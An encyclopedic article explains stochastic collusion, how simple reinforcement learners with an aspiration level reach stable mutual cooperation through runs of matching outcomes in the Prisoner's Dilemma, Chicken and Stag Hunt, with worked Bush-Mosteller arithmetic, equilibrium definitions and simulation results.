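# Stochastic Collusion: How Reinforcement Learners Reach Stable Cooperation by Chance

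## Social dilemmas and learners with an aspiration level

Stochastic collusion is a process in which simple learners reach stable cooperation through a run of luck. Each learner repeats choices that gave good enough results and gradually moves away from those that did not. It does not plan ahead and has no information about the other learners' aims. When two such learners happen to make matching choices several times in a row, both can end up cooperating so reliably that neither has reason to change. The sociologist Michael Macy named the process in 1991, and he and Andreas Flache developed it in computer simulations published in 2002. The process has more recently become relevant to regulators because some firms now set prices with software that learns by trial and error, and two such programs might settle on high prices even though nobody designed them to.

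### Three social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each participant has a reason to defect. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) repeats the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that resource depletion, pollution and overpopulation all involve this tension. The smallest version has two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. There are four possible payoffs. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment).

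In every game below, a player is better off when the other cooperates, whatever the player itself does, but the reasons for defecting differ between games. One reason is greed, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, which exists when T is larger than R. The other is fear, the loss from being exploited, which exists when P is larger than S. Macy and Flache built three games by arranging the same four payoffs, 4, 3, 1 and 0, in different orders.

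| Game | Order of payoffs | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Fear |

Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, illustrate all three dilemmas with a work team that can earn a bonus. If the bonus requires great effort from every member, the game is Stag Hunt, and each member is glad to work if the others do. If only some members need to work, the game is Chicken. Each member would rather leave the work to colleagues, but will work if the team would otherwise lose the bonus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one person's effort improves the odds of the bonus too little to be worthwhile for that person. Everyone is then tempted to shirk, although everyone would rather work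 and get the bonus than have the whole team shirk.

The usual tool for predicting play is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to each other, so that no player can gain by changing only their own (Izquierdo 2008, *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*). In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better reply to either move. Both players then get 1, when they could each have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports a common view that the puzzle is a conflict between individual and group rationality.

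Chicken and Stag Hunt each have more than one equilibrium even in one round. In Chicken the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so there are two equilibria in which one player exploits the other, and the theory doesn't determine which player does so. Stag Hunt has an equilibrium where both cooperate and another where both defect. With the payoffs in the table, both games also have an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1/2.

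A player's maximin is the largest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. The maximin is 1 in all three games, and a player secures it by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt and by cooperating in Chicken.

Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation an equilibrium, but it can make many other outcomes equilibria too. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability d, and that each follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good". A player who keeps to the rule expects 3 per round, a total of 3/(1 − d). A player who breaks it gets 4 at once and 1 per round afterwards, a total of 4 + d/(1 − d). Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever d is one third or more, so permanent cooperation is then an equilibrium. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating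 alone with someone who never will. If d is high enough, similar threats can sustain other patterns, such as cooperating only in even-numbered rounds. Such results are called folk theorems. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that even a stricter version of Nash equilibrium places virtually no restriction on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Nash equilibrium alone therefore cannot predict whether a particular pair will cooperate. It also doesn't explain how players who cannot communicate would align their expectations, a question Izquierdo raises.

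### Learning from satisfaction and disappointment

In the calculation above, players cooperate because they foresee retaliation. Macy and Flache assume no such foresight, and the learners in stochastic collusion respond only to what their last choice brought them. Evolutionary game theory also does without foresight, but it follows strategies that spread or die out across a population, while a learning model follows one individual, whose own habits compete from round to round.

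The psychological basis is the law of effect, which Flache and Macy summarize as "pleasure stamps in, pain stamps out." Edward Thorndike drew the law from animal experiments that he began publishing in 1898. An animal that responds to a situation and then feels satisfaction becomes more likely to respond the same way when the situation returns. Discomfort makes the response less likely, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

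To apply this to a game, a modeller has to decide which payoffs count as pleasure. A learner treats payoffs above its aspiration level, A, as satisfactory and payoffs below A as unsatisfactory. For example, a payoff of 3 satisfies a learner with an aspiration level of 2 but disappoints one with an aspiration level of 3.5.

Unlike the rational players of game theory, these learners judge a payoff against their aspiration level, A, rather than against what another choice would have earned, and this helps them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner with A = 2 that earns 3 by cooperating becomes more inclined to cooperate, even though defecting would have earned 4. Herbert Simon and James March called this settling for the good enough "satisficing". If the same learner defects against a defector, it receives 1, and by the standards of Nash equilibrium it chose correctly, since cooperating would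 have brought 0. But because 1 is below 2, the learner shifts towards cooperation. Flache and Macy call this "dissatisficing". A rational player who knew the payoffs would never do it, but it is half of what gets learners out of mutual defection.

Izquierdo and colleagues consider reinforcement learning most plausible for animals with limited reasoning, and for people who know only their own payoff and may not realise that someone else's choices affect it.

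### The Bush-Mosteller rule

In 1955, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller turned the law of effect into a mathematical model of learning. Macy and Flache used a variant of this model. In each round, a learner cooperates with some probability and otherwise defects. After the round, it adjusts this probability in two steps.

It first converts its payoff into a stimulus, s:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest absolute gap between A and any of T, R, P and S)

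The division keeps s between −1 and 1. A positive stimulus works as a reward and a negative one as a punishment. The learner then updates p, the probability of the action it has just taken:

if s is positive, new p = p + (1 − p) × l × s

if s is negative, new p = p + p × l × s

Here l is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome can move the learner. The factor (1 − p) is the distance left to certainty. A reward closes a fixed fraction of that distance, while a punishment removes a fixed fraction of p. The update uses nothing else, so the other player's choice and payoff matter only through their effect on the learner's own payoff.

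Macy and Flache set A to 2 in their baseline simulations. Flache and Macy justify this value as the payoff a player would expect before learning anything. If both players choose at random, the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equally likely, and their average is 2. In all three games, mutual cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both players.

With A = 2, the largest gap between the aspiration level and any payoff is also 2, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the stimulus is +1 for T, +0.5 for R, −0.5 for P and −1 for S. Suppose that both learners start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and that l is 0.5. If both cooperate, each receives 3, the stimulus is +0.5, and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. If both defect, each receives 1, the stimulus is −0.5, and the probability of defecting falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the probability of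 cooperating also rises to 0.625.

| Learner's choice | Other's choice | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of repeating the choice | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | +0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | −0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 4 | +1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

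The last column takes only two values. Whenever the choices match, both learners become more cooperative, and it makes no difference whether they matched on cooperation or on defection. Whenever the choices differ, both become less cooperative: the exploited player because cooperating hurt, the exploiter because defecting paid. The pattern holds from any starting probability, not just 0.5. A match closes a quarter of the distance to certain cooperation, and a mismatch cuts the probability of cooperating in half. Two learners that start out alike will stay alike. (The exact symmetry comes from placing A midway between R and P, and midway between T and S. Other aspiration levels spoil it.)

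At a starting probability of 0.5, a mismatch lowers the learners' probability of cooperating by more than a match raises it. The four outcomes are equally likely, and the average of the last column is 0.4375, so a round makes the pair less cooperative on average. But if the learners happen to match five times in a row, in any mixture of joint cooperation and joint defection, their probabilities of cooperating climb through 0.63, 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84 to 0.88. The chance of such a run starting from 0.5 is about 8 per cent. After it, the chance that the next round will also match has risen from 0.5 to 0.79, and nearly all of those matches will be mutual cooperation. A single mismatch at that point would still return both learners to 0.44. The downward tendency and the occasional escape from it correspond to the self-correcting and self-reinforcing equilibria that Macy and Flache describe.

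The same arithmetic gives a first hint of why the games differ. In Chicken, mutual defection brings the worst payoff, 0, and raises both learners' probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.75. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation brings the best payoff, 4, and has the same effect. The average probability over the four outcomes stays at 0.5 in both games but drops in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the first step works against cooperation only when greed and fear are both present.

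### Where the name comes from

Psychologists applied learning models to games well before Macy. In *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games*, a chapter in a volume that Bush edited with William Estes, Atkinson and Suppes tried to account for the behaviour of pairs of people with a Markov model of learning. In a Markov model, the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. The Bush-Mosteller learners above fit that description because the chances of what they do next depend only on their two current probabilities of cooperating. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the Bush-Mosteller model to the Prisoner's Dilemma in their 1965 book of that name.

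Macy took up Rapoport and Chammah's application in "Learning to Cooperate: Stochastic and Tacit Collusion in Social Exchange" (*American Journal of Sociology*, 1991). According to Flache and Macy's later account, the article showed how a random sequence of matching outcomes can carry learners that seek reward and avoid punishment out of mutual defection and into stable cooperation. Macy called this escape stochastic collusion. In 2002, Flache and Macy extended the claim beyond one learning rule in *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning*, which treats the Bush-Mosteller model and the Roth-Erev model, a rival formula for learning from payoffs, as special cases of a more general model and reports that both predict stochastic collusion.

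"Stochastic" means governed by chance. "Collusion" is the more misleading word. In ordinary speech, people who collude have an agreement, usually a secret one. Competition law uses the word more broadly, distinguishing explicit collusion, where firms communicate about what they will do, from tacit collusion, where they do not. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives examples of markets in which firms could reach collusive profits without communicating. In the standard economic account, even tacit colluders keep their prices up because each expects the others to retaliate if it does not, much like the players who cooperate until someone defects.

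In stochastic collusion, the learners exchange no messages and reach no understanding. They cannot intend to cooperate, since they have no idea that another player exists. Like the members of a cartel, they still reach a joint outcome that suits both of them better than mutual defection. If the two players are firms and "cooperating" means charging a high price, their customers pay more. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) lists the design of competition law for pricing algorithms among the reasons for studying such learners. The paper also reports disagreement about whether independent learners cooperate spontaneously. Some researchers find that they can, without any explicit intent, while others argue that this is unlikely unless a designer builds in features that promote it.

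## Self-reinforcing equilibrium compared with Nash equilibrium

Bush-Mosteller learners never work out a best reply, so Nash equilibrium may predict their eventual behaviour poorly. Macy and Flache described that behaviour with two other equilibria. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE), each player chooses one action with certainty and finds the resulting payoff satisfactory, so the reward reinforces that choice. In a self-correcting equilibrium (SCE), the players mix cooperation and defection, and rewards and punishments on average push them back to the same mix when they drift from it.

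### Deriving both equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Consider again the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of 2, and suppose both learners cooperate with the same probability, p. The results also apply to learners that start with different probabilities, because the gap between them shrinks every round. It is multiplied by 1 − l/2 when the learners choose the same action and by 1 − l when they choose different ones.

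The two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a match raises p by l(1 − p)/2. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and a mismatch lowers p by lp. The expected change in one round is therefore

[p² + (1 − p)²] × l(1 − p)/2 − 2p(1 − p) × lp = l(1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²)

This is zero at two points. The first is the SCE, at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366, where the last bracket is zero. The bracket is positive below this value, so p tends to rise, and negative above it, so p tends to fall. The second is the SRE, at p = 1, where both players are certain to cooperate, earn 3 each, and keep cooperating forever. Izquierdo and colleagues also find one SCE and one SRE in this game, at the same values.

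At the SCE, both players cooperate in only 13 per cent of rounds. A player's average payoff there is 1 + 2p, or 1.73, where p is each player's probability of cooperating. This is more than the 1 each would get from constant mutual defection but less than the aspiration level of 2, so the learners are dissatisfied on average and keep changing.

The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect where the equilibria lie, but it does affect how closely learners stay to the SCE. With l = 0.5, a single match takes a pair from 0.37 to 0.52, and a single mismatch takes it down to 0.18. Fast learners therefore keep jumping above and below the SCE and are rarely at it.

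### The route from one equilibrium to the other

Stochastic collusion is the passage from the SCE to the SRE. The table below follows a pair with l = 0.5 that starts at the SCE and keeps matching. (Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to 100.)

| Matches in a row so far | p | Next round: both cooperate | Next round: both defect | Next round: mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
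| 1 | 0.52 | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 72% | 2% | 26% |

The first match is three times as likely to be mutual defection as mutual cooperation, so the escape usually begins with an outcome that disappoints both players. One match is enough to lift p above 0.5. Whenever both players' probabilities exceed 0.5, mutual cooperation is the most likely of the four possible outcomes. From then on, p rises mostly through reward, as each round of mutual cooperation makes the next more likely. By the fifth match, both learners cooperate in almost three rounds out of four.

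Most attempts fail, since the chance of five matches in a row from the SCE is about 6 per cent. A mismatch after five matches drops p to 0.42, still slightly above the SCE, so the learners are roughly back where they started and can try again. A slower learner needs a longer run of matches to cover the same distance, which makes each attempt much less likely to succeed.

### Why the average points away from cooperation

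The expected change is negative everywhere between 0.366 and 1, so learners on average move away from cooperation even when they are close to it. This seems to contradict the idea that cooperation reinforces itself.

If a pair starts at p = 0.9 with l = 0.5, both players cooperate in 81 per cent of cases, and p rises to 0.925. In 18 per cent of cases one player defects, and p falls to 0.45. In 1 per cent both defect, which also raises p to 0.925. If 1,000 such pairs played one round, about 820 would become more cooperative, but the average p across all 1,000 would fall from 0.9 to 0.84.

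The expected loss stays about four times the expected gain however close p gets to 1. Let e = 1 − p be the small probability of defecting. A mismatch has a probability of about 2e and lowers p by about l, so the expected loss is about 2le. A match is nearly certain but raises p by only le/2, so the expected gain is about le/2.

Izquierdo and colleagues found that the expected movement in this game leads towards the SCE from every state except the SRE itself, while the most likely movement leads towards the SRE from any state in which both probabilities exceed 0.5. A pair that starts with a high probability of cooperating has a considerable chance of never breaking off. Starting from 0.9, the probability that both players cooperate in every future round is 0.9² × 0.925² × 0.944² and so on, which Izquierdo and colleagues put at about 44 per cent. The product does not shrink to zero because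 its factors approach 1 so quickly. From a starting probability of 0.5, it is less than 1 per cent.

So nearly half of the pairs at 0.9 never defect again, and the others eventually get another chance at an unbroken run of cooperation, so cooperating pairs accumulate even though the average movement is away from cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues proved that every pair in this game ends up cooperating, though slow learners may take an extremely long time to do so. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2008) therefore warn, in *Expected Motion in 2x2 Symmetric Games Played by Reinforcement Learners*, that expected motion is most useful for the temporary phases of learning, particularly at low learning rates, and can mislead about the final outcome.

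A pair starting from mixed behaviour never quite reaches the SRE, because each match closes only part of the remaining distance. Yet Macy and Flache reported settings in which every simulation run "locked in" to mutual cooperation. This apparent contradiction prompted Izquierdo and colleagues to investigate. They point out that a run whose probabilities equal exactly 1 must have departed from the model, perhaps through rounding errors.

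### Repairing the definitions

Izquierdo and colleagues also found that Macy and Flache had never clearly defined an SRE and had used the term in several senses. Sometimes it meant a state in which both players are certain of their actions. Elsewhere it meant any outcome that satisfies both players, or an endless sequence of such outcomes.

Whether a pair is in an SRE depends on which of these senses is meant. Suppose that two learners at p = 0.9 have just cooperated. If an SRE is a satisfactory outcome, they are in one now, but so is any pair at the SCE that happens to cooperate once. If it is an endless sequence, nobody can yet say whether they are in one, because either of them may defect again. If it is a state of certainty, they are approaching one but will never quite reach it.

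Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, define a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE) as an absorbing state, which the players can never leave, in which both receive a positive stimulus. This makes SREs easy to find, because there is one for every outcome in which each player's payoff exceeds their aspiration level.

A more serious fault of the SCE was that its definition did not guarantee self-correction. Flache and Macy required only that the expected change be zero and that both reward and punishment remain possible. A point can meet these conditions even if nothing pushes the system back after a small deviation.

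Izquierdo and colleagues gave an example from Stag Hunt with A = 0.5. The largest gap between the aspiration level and a payoff is now 3.5, so the stimulus is 1 for mutual cooperation, 5/7 for defecting against a cooperator, 1/7 for mutual defection and −1/7 for cooperating against a defector. For two learners with the same p, the expected change works out as

l × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)/7

At p = 0.5 the expected change is zero, and a player may still receive either a reward or a punishment, so the state meets Flache and Macy's definition. But if both learners are slightly above 0.5 the expected change is positive, and if both are slightly below it the expected change is negative, so on average they move further away. The average movement brings them back only when one is slightly above 0.5 and the other is equally far below. The point is therefore a saddle, meaning that it is stable in one direction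 and unstable in another.

The repaired definition requires stability in every direction. Izquierdo and colleagues treat the expected movement as a smooth flow, which is a good approximation when learning is slow, and define an SCE as a point of rest that attracts every path starting close enough to it. The SCE at 0.366 in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this definition, but the point at 0.5 in the Stag Hunt example does not.

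Under the new definitions, a state can be both an SRE and an SCE. The state in which both players are certain to cooperate is an SRE in both the Stag Hunt example and the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2. In the Stag Hunt it is also an SCE, because the average movement near it leads towards it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is not an SCE, because the average movement near it leads away.

### A satisfactory payoff or a best reply

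An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player could earn more by switching actions alone. It is a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE) if each player's payoff exceeds its aspiration level, A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2, mutual cooperation is an SRE because it gives each player 3, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because either player could earn more by defecting. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium but not an SRE, because it gives each player only 1.

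A player in a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE) may be able to earn more by defecting. It keeps cooperating because it is satisfied with its payoff, and it never tries defecting because its probability of cooperating is 1.

The table compares the equilibria of the three games. The first three rows use Macy and Flache's baseline aspiration level, and the last shows how a lower one changes the result.

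| Game | A | Nash equilibria of a single round | SREs | SCE with mixed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | Both defect | Both cooperate | p = 0.37 |
| Chicken | 2 | One cooperates and the other defects (two equilibria); both cooperate with probability 0.5 | Both cooperate | p = 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | Both cooperate; both defect; both cooperate with probability 0.5 | Both cooperate | p = 0.5 |
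| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.5 | Both defect | Both cooperate; both defect | None |

In Chicken, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the SRE is not a Nash equilibrium. Chicken's two one-sided Nash equilibria give the exploited player 1, the most it can get against a defector, so a player who compared the two actions would keep cooperating. But a learner with A = 2 is dissatisfied with a payoff of 1 and begins to defect, so one-sided exploitation cannot last.

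Stag Hunt is the only one of the three games in which the SRE at A = 2 is also a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium allows both permanent mutual cooperation and permanent mutual defection, but the learning model rules out the latter when the learners' aspiration level is above 1.

In both Chicken and Stag Hunt, the payoffs happen to put the SCE at the same point as the Nash equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 0.5. The two are defined differently: at the Nash equilibrium each player would earn the same on average from either action, while at the SCE the upward and downward changes in a learner's probability of cooperating cancel out. If T in Chicken were 5 instead of 4, with A still at 2, the Nash probability would fall to 0.33 and the SCE only to 0.45.

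The last row shows the effect of lowering the aspiration level A from 2 to 0.5. The payoffs and the Nash equilibrium stay the same, but a payoff of 1 is now satisfactory, so mutual defection reinforces itself just as mutual cooperation does. No mixed SCE remains, and the expected movement from any mixed state is towards defection. Even so, when Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs starting at 0.9 with l = 0.5, about 70 per cent ended in mutual cooperation and about 30 per cent in mutual defection. Which of the two SREs a pair reaches depends on its starting point and early luck.

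Finding a Nash equilibrium requires only the payoffs. Finding an SRE also requires a number, A, for the payoff each player regards as good enough, which an outside observer usually cannot see. If a modeller may choose A freely after watching people play, almost any steady outcome of these games could count as an SRE. The prediction is testable only when A is set independently of the observed behaviour, as Flache and Macy tried to do by setting it at the average of the four payoffs.

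### Cooperation without threats

The comparison so far is somewhat unfair because it uses the Nash equilibrium of a single round, while the learners play many. When the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, mutual cooperation can also be a Nash equilibrium. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* cites earlier work that found four types of symmetric equilibrium among players who respond only to the previous round: both cooperate, both defect, they take turns, or they use "equalizers", strategies that hold the other player's payoff at a fixed level. With A = 2, only mutual cooperation is an SRE in the learning model. Taking turns, for example, gives one of the players 0 in each round, and that player would not be satisfied.

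Mutual cooperation therefore appears in both theories, but for different reasons. In a repeated-game equilibrium, the threat of retaliation keeps each player cooperating. A Bush-Mosteller learner's strategy is a single probability, with no rule such as "if the other defects, then defect", so a learner near the SRE cooperates unconditionally.

The two explanations predict different behavior when another round is unlikely or when both players know which round is the last. A player who looks ahead defects if the chance of meeting again falls below the one in three needed for the threat to work. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect there and, by the usual backward reasoning, in every earlier round. Two learners close to the SRE would keep cooperating in both situations, because their updating rule doesn't depend on the chance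 of another round or the number of rounds left.

A forced defection would also distinguish the two equilibria. Suppose two pairs have been cooperating for a long time and an experimenter makes one member of each pair defect once. In a pair that follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good", the victim defects from the next round on, and the player who defected ends up worse off. In a pair of learners with l = 0.5, both players' probabilities of cooperating fall from nearly 1 to about 0.5. The defector's payoff of 4 reinforces defection, whereas a deterrent would discourage it.

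A learner that meets defection does, however, become less likely to cooperate, which can look like retaliation from outside even though the learner has made no threat. Suppose that a player always defects against a slow learner with A = 2. When the learner cooperates, it gets 0 and shifts towards defection. When it defects, it gets 1 and shifts back towards cooperation. These shifts balance when it cooperates in about 41 per cent of rounds, so the permanent defector earns 4 × 0.41 + 1 × 0.59, or about 2.2 per round. In this example, permanent defection earns less in the long run than mutual cooperation, which would give each player 3 per round.

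*Walking out of Social Traps* (Macy, 1989) built on this resemblance by interpreting reciprocity as operant conditioning, in which players shape each other's behaviour by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, without understanding how their relationship works. A learner's behaviour is therefore "unconditional" only within a round. Over many rounds, its willingness to cooperate depends on how the other player has treated it.

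The lack of explicit conditions also comes from a modelling choice, since Macy and Flache's learners can only cooperate or defect. Izquierdo and colleagues mention a 2001 study in which Ido Erev and Alvin Roth let learners choose whole strategies as well as single moves. One of these strategies was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A learner with that option can develop a conditional habit through the same reward process.

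### Other learning rules

Some simple learners tend towards Nash equilibrium. In *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games*, Zschache (2016) simulated learners that shift towards whichever action has brought the better average return so far. Like the Bush-Mosteller learners, they have no information about the other player, but the results suggest that they will probably end up at a pure Nash equilibrium in games that have one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection.

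A Bush-Mosteller learner compares its payoff only with its aspiration level, whereas a melioration learner compares the payoffs of its two actions, which is closer to the Nash test. Learning from one's own payoffs can therefore produce stochastic collusion only if the learner can also be satisfied with less than the most it could get.

Cooperation outside the Nash equilibrium may not require the aspiration level used in the Bush-Mosteller rule. In *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and Galla (2022) analysed a broad family of rules called experience-weighted attraction. A player using such a rule keeps a score for each action and updates it from the payoffs the action earned and, to a degree the modeller sets, from those it would have earned. Some settings produce ordinary reinforcement learning, and others produce best-reply behaviour. In their analysis,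 learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma can settle at mutual cooperation for some settings in between. Whether they cooperate therefore depends on the details of how they learn.

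## Two-player simulations: aspiration levels, fear and greed

Any pair of learners with an aspiration level of 2 can escape to mutual cooperation, but the arithmetic so far does not show how many do so within a reasonable time. Macy and Flache ran simulations to find out and published two sets in 2002, one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the other in *Stochastic collusion and the power law of learning*.

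Flache and Macy simulated 1,000 pairs of learners for each game and aspiration level. Both learners started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and had a learning rate of 0.5. They consider this learning rate high, close to a rule of always repeating satisfying choices and always changing unsatisfying ones. The lock-in rate is the share of pairs that settled on mutual cooperation within 250 rounds.

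| Aspiration level | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| 2.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

With 1,000 pairs per cell, luck could shift these rates by about 0.03 at most, so the differences are real features of the model.

### Greed and fear at an aspiration level of 2

When A is 2, mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing equilibrium in all three games. Yet a third of the pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma had not reached it after 250 rounds, compared with 4 per cent in Chicken and none in Stag Hunt. The stimuli explain much of the gap. The next table shows how each outcome changes a learner's probability of cooperating, p, when l is 0.5. It gives increases as a share of 1 − p and decreases as a share of p.

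| Outcome for the learner | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | gains 25% | gains 25% | gains 50% |
| Both defect | gains 25% | gains 50% | gains 25% |
| Learner exploits the other | loses 50% | loses 50% | loses 25% |
| Other exploits the learner | loses 50% | loses 25% | loses 50% |

The payoffs 4 and 0 are furthest from the aspiration level, so they have the strongest effects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 4 for exploiting the other (greed) and 0 for being exploited (fear), so both of the strongest effects work against cooperation. In Chicken, which has no fear, mutual defection gives both players 0, which pushes them towards cooperating. In Stag Hunt, which has no greed, mutual cooperation gives both players 4, which makes them keep cooperating.

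A defection also damages cooperation less when only fear or only greed is present. Suppose two learners each cooperate with probability 0.9 and one of them defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both probabilities fall to 0.45, so the chance that both players cooperate in the next round is 20 per cent. In Chicken the exploiter's probability falls to 0.45 but the exploited player's only to 0.68. In Stag Hunt these two figures are reversed. In both games the chance of mutual cooperation is then 30 per cent.

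The combined effect of greed and fear has a simple formula. Take two learners with the same p, and assume that R and T satisfy them while P and S do not. Leaving out a common factor, the four outcomes change p as follows:

- Mutual cooperation, with probability p², raises it by (1 − p)(R − A).
- Mutual defection, with probability (1 − p)², raises it by (1 − p)(A − P).
- Exploiting the other, with probability p(1 − p), lowers it by p(T − A).
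- Being exploited, also with probability p(1 − p), lowers it by p(A − S).

The average change is zero when

((1 − p)/p)² = 1 + [(T − R) + (P − S)] / (A − P)

The square bracket contains greed, T − R, plus fear, P − S. If their sum is positive, the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) lies below 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma greed and fear are both 1, so with A = 2 the right-hand side is 3 and p is 0.37, as before. In Chicken greed is 1 but fear is −1, because a player prefers being exploited to mutual defection. In Stag Hunt fear is 1 and greed is −1. Greed and fear cancel out in these last two games, so the SCE is 0.5.

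Chicken and Stag Hunt thus share an SCE, but Stag Hunt still has the higher lock-in rate because mutual cooperation reinforces itself more quickly there. If each player starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, the chance that both cooperate in every future round is about 8 per cent in Stag Hunt and less than 1 per cent in Chicken.

Flache and Macy add that settling for a good-enough outcome matters less in Stag Hunt, where exploitation has a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. Their example of a single Prisoner's Dilemma run also shows that the process can be untidy, as cooperation broke down frequently between rounds 20 and 60, but the pair recovered.

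### The window of workable aspirations

Macy and Flache concluded that stochastic collusion works only within a narrow range of aspiration levels. The upper limit is R, which is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and 4 in Stag Hunt. The lower limit is the maximin, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself, which is 1 in all three games.

If players aspire to more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, that outcome disappoints both of them and they move away from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with an aspiration level of A = 3.5, for example, only a player who defects while the other cooperates is satisfied, and the other soon stops cooperating. No outcome satisfies both players, so they never settle on one.

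When the aspiration level is below the maximin, cooperation can still reinforce itself, but so can worse outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, both players are content with the payoff of 1 they get from mutual defection. In Chicken, the exploited player is content with a payoff of 1, so one player can exploit the other indefinitely. Macy and Flache found that these poor outcomes attract learners more strongly than mutual cooperation does.

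In the Prisoner's Dilemma with A between 0 and 1, mutual defection makes both players more inclined to defect. So does one-sided exploitation, because it rewards the defector and punishes the cooperator. Only mutual cooperation makes them more cooperative. In Chicken, a pair choosing at random reaches one-sided exploitation in half of all rounds and mutual cooperation in a quarter, and each outcome reinforces itself. Stag Hunt is more evenly balanced, because mutual cooperation brings a much larger reward than mutual defection. If A falls below 0, every outcome in every game satisfies both players, and a pair can get stuck repeating whatever it happened to do first.

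The aspiration levels 1.05 and 2.95 lie just inside the limits for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is still the only self-reinforcing equilibrium at these levels, so the low lock-in rates must have another explanation.

With A = 2.95, a payoff of 3 exceeds the aspiration level by only 0.05. The stimulus is 0.05/2.95, or 0.017, so a round of mutual cooperation moves each player's probability of cooperating less than 1 per cent of the way to 1. Even if both players cooperated in all 250 rounds, that probability would rise only from 0.5 to 0.94. A single defection against a cooperator would halve the cooperator's probability. In Chicken the reward is just as small, and being exploited once would cut the probability by about a third. The zeros in the table therefore show only that cooperation could not take hold within 250 rounds, not that it never could.

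Stag Hunt does better at 2.95 because its upper limit is 4. Mutual cooperation still brings a clear reward, but it now closes only 18 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 50. Successful runs take longer to build and are more likely to break off early, and the lock-in rate falls from 1.0 to 0.64.

With A = 1.05, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma falls only 0.05 short of the aspiration level, so learners have little reason to leave it. If a pair's probability of cooperating has dropped to 0.05, lifting it above 0.37 takes two rounds of mutual defection with A = 2 but 48 with A = 1.05. The right-hand side of the SCE formula is 41, which puts the SCE at 0.135. At that point, both players cooperate in fewer than 2 per cent of rounds.

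Cooperation is hard to start when the aspiration level A is near the bottom of the window, but it is more stable once it has begun, because a payoff of 3 is a larger reward to a learner that expects only 1.05. If both players start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating, the chance that they never defect again is about 54 per cent when A is 1.05, 44 per cent when A is 2, and practically zero when A is 2.95, near the top of the window.

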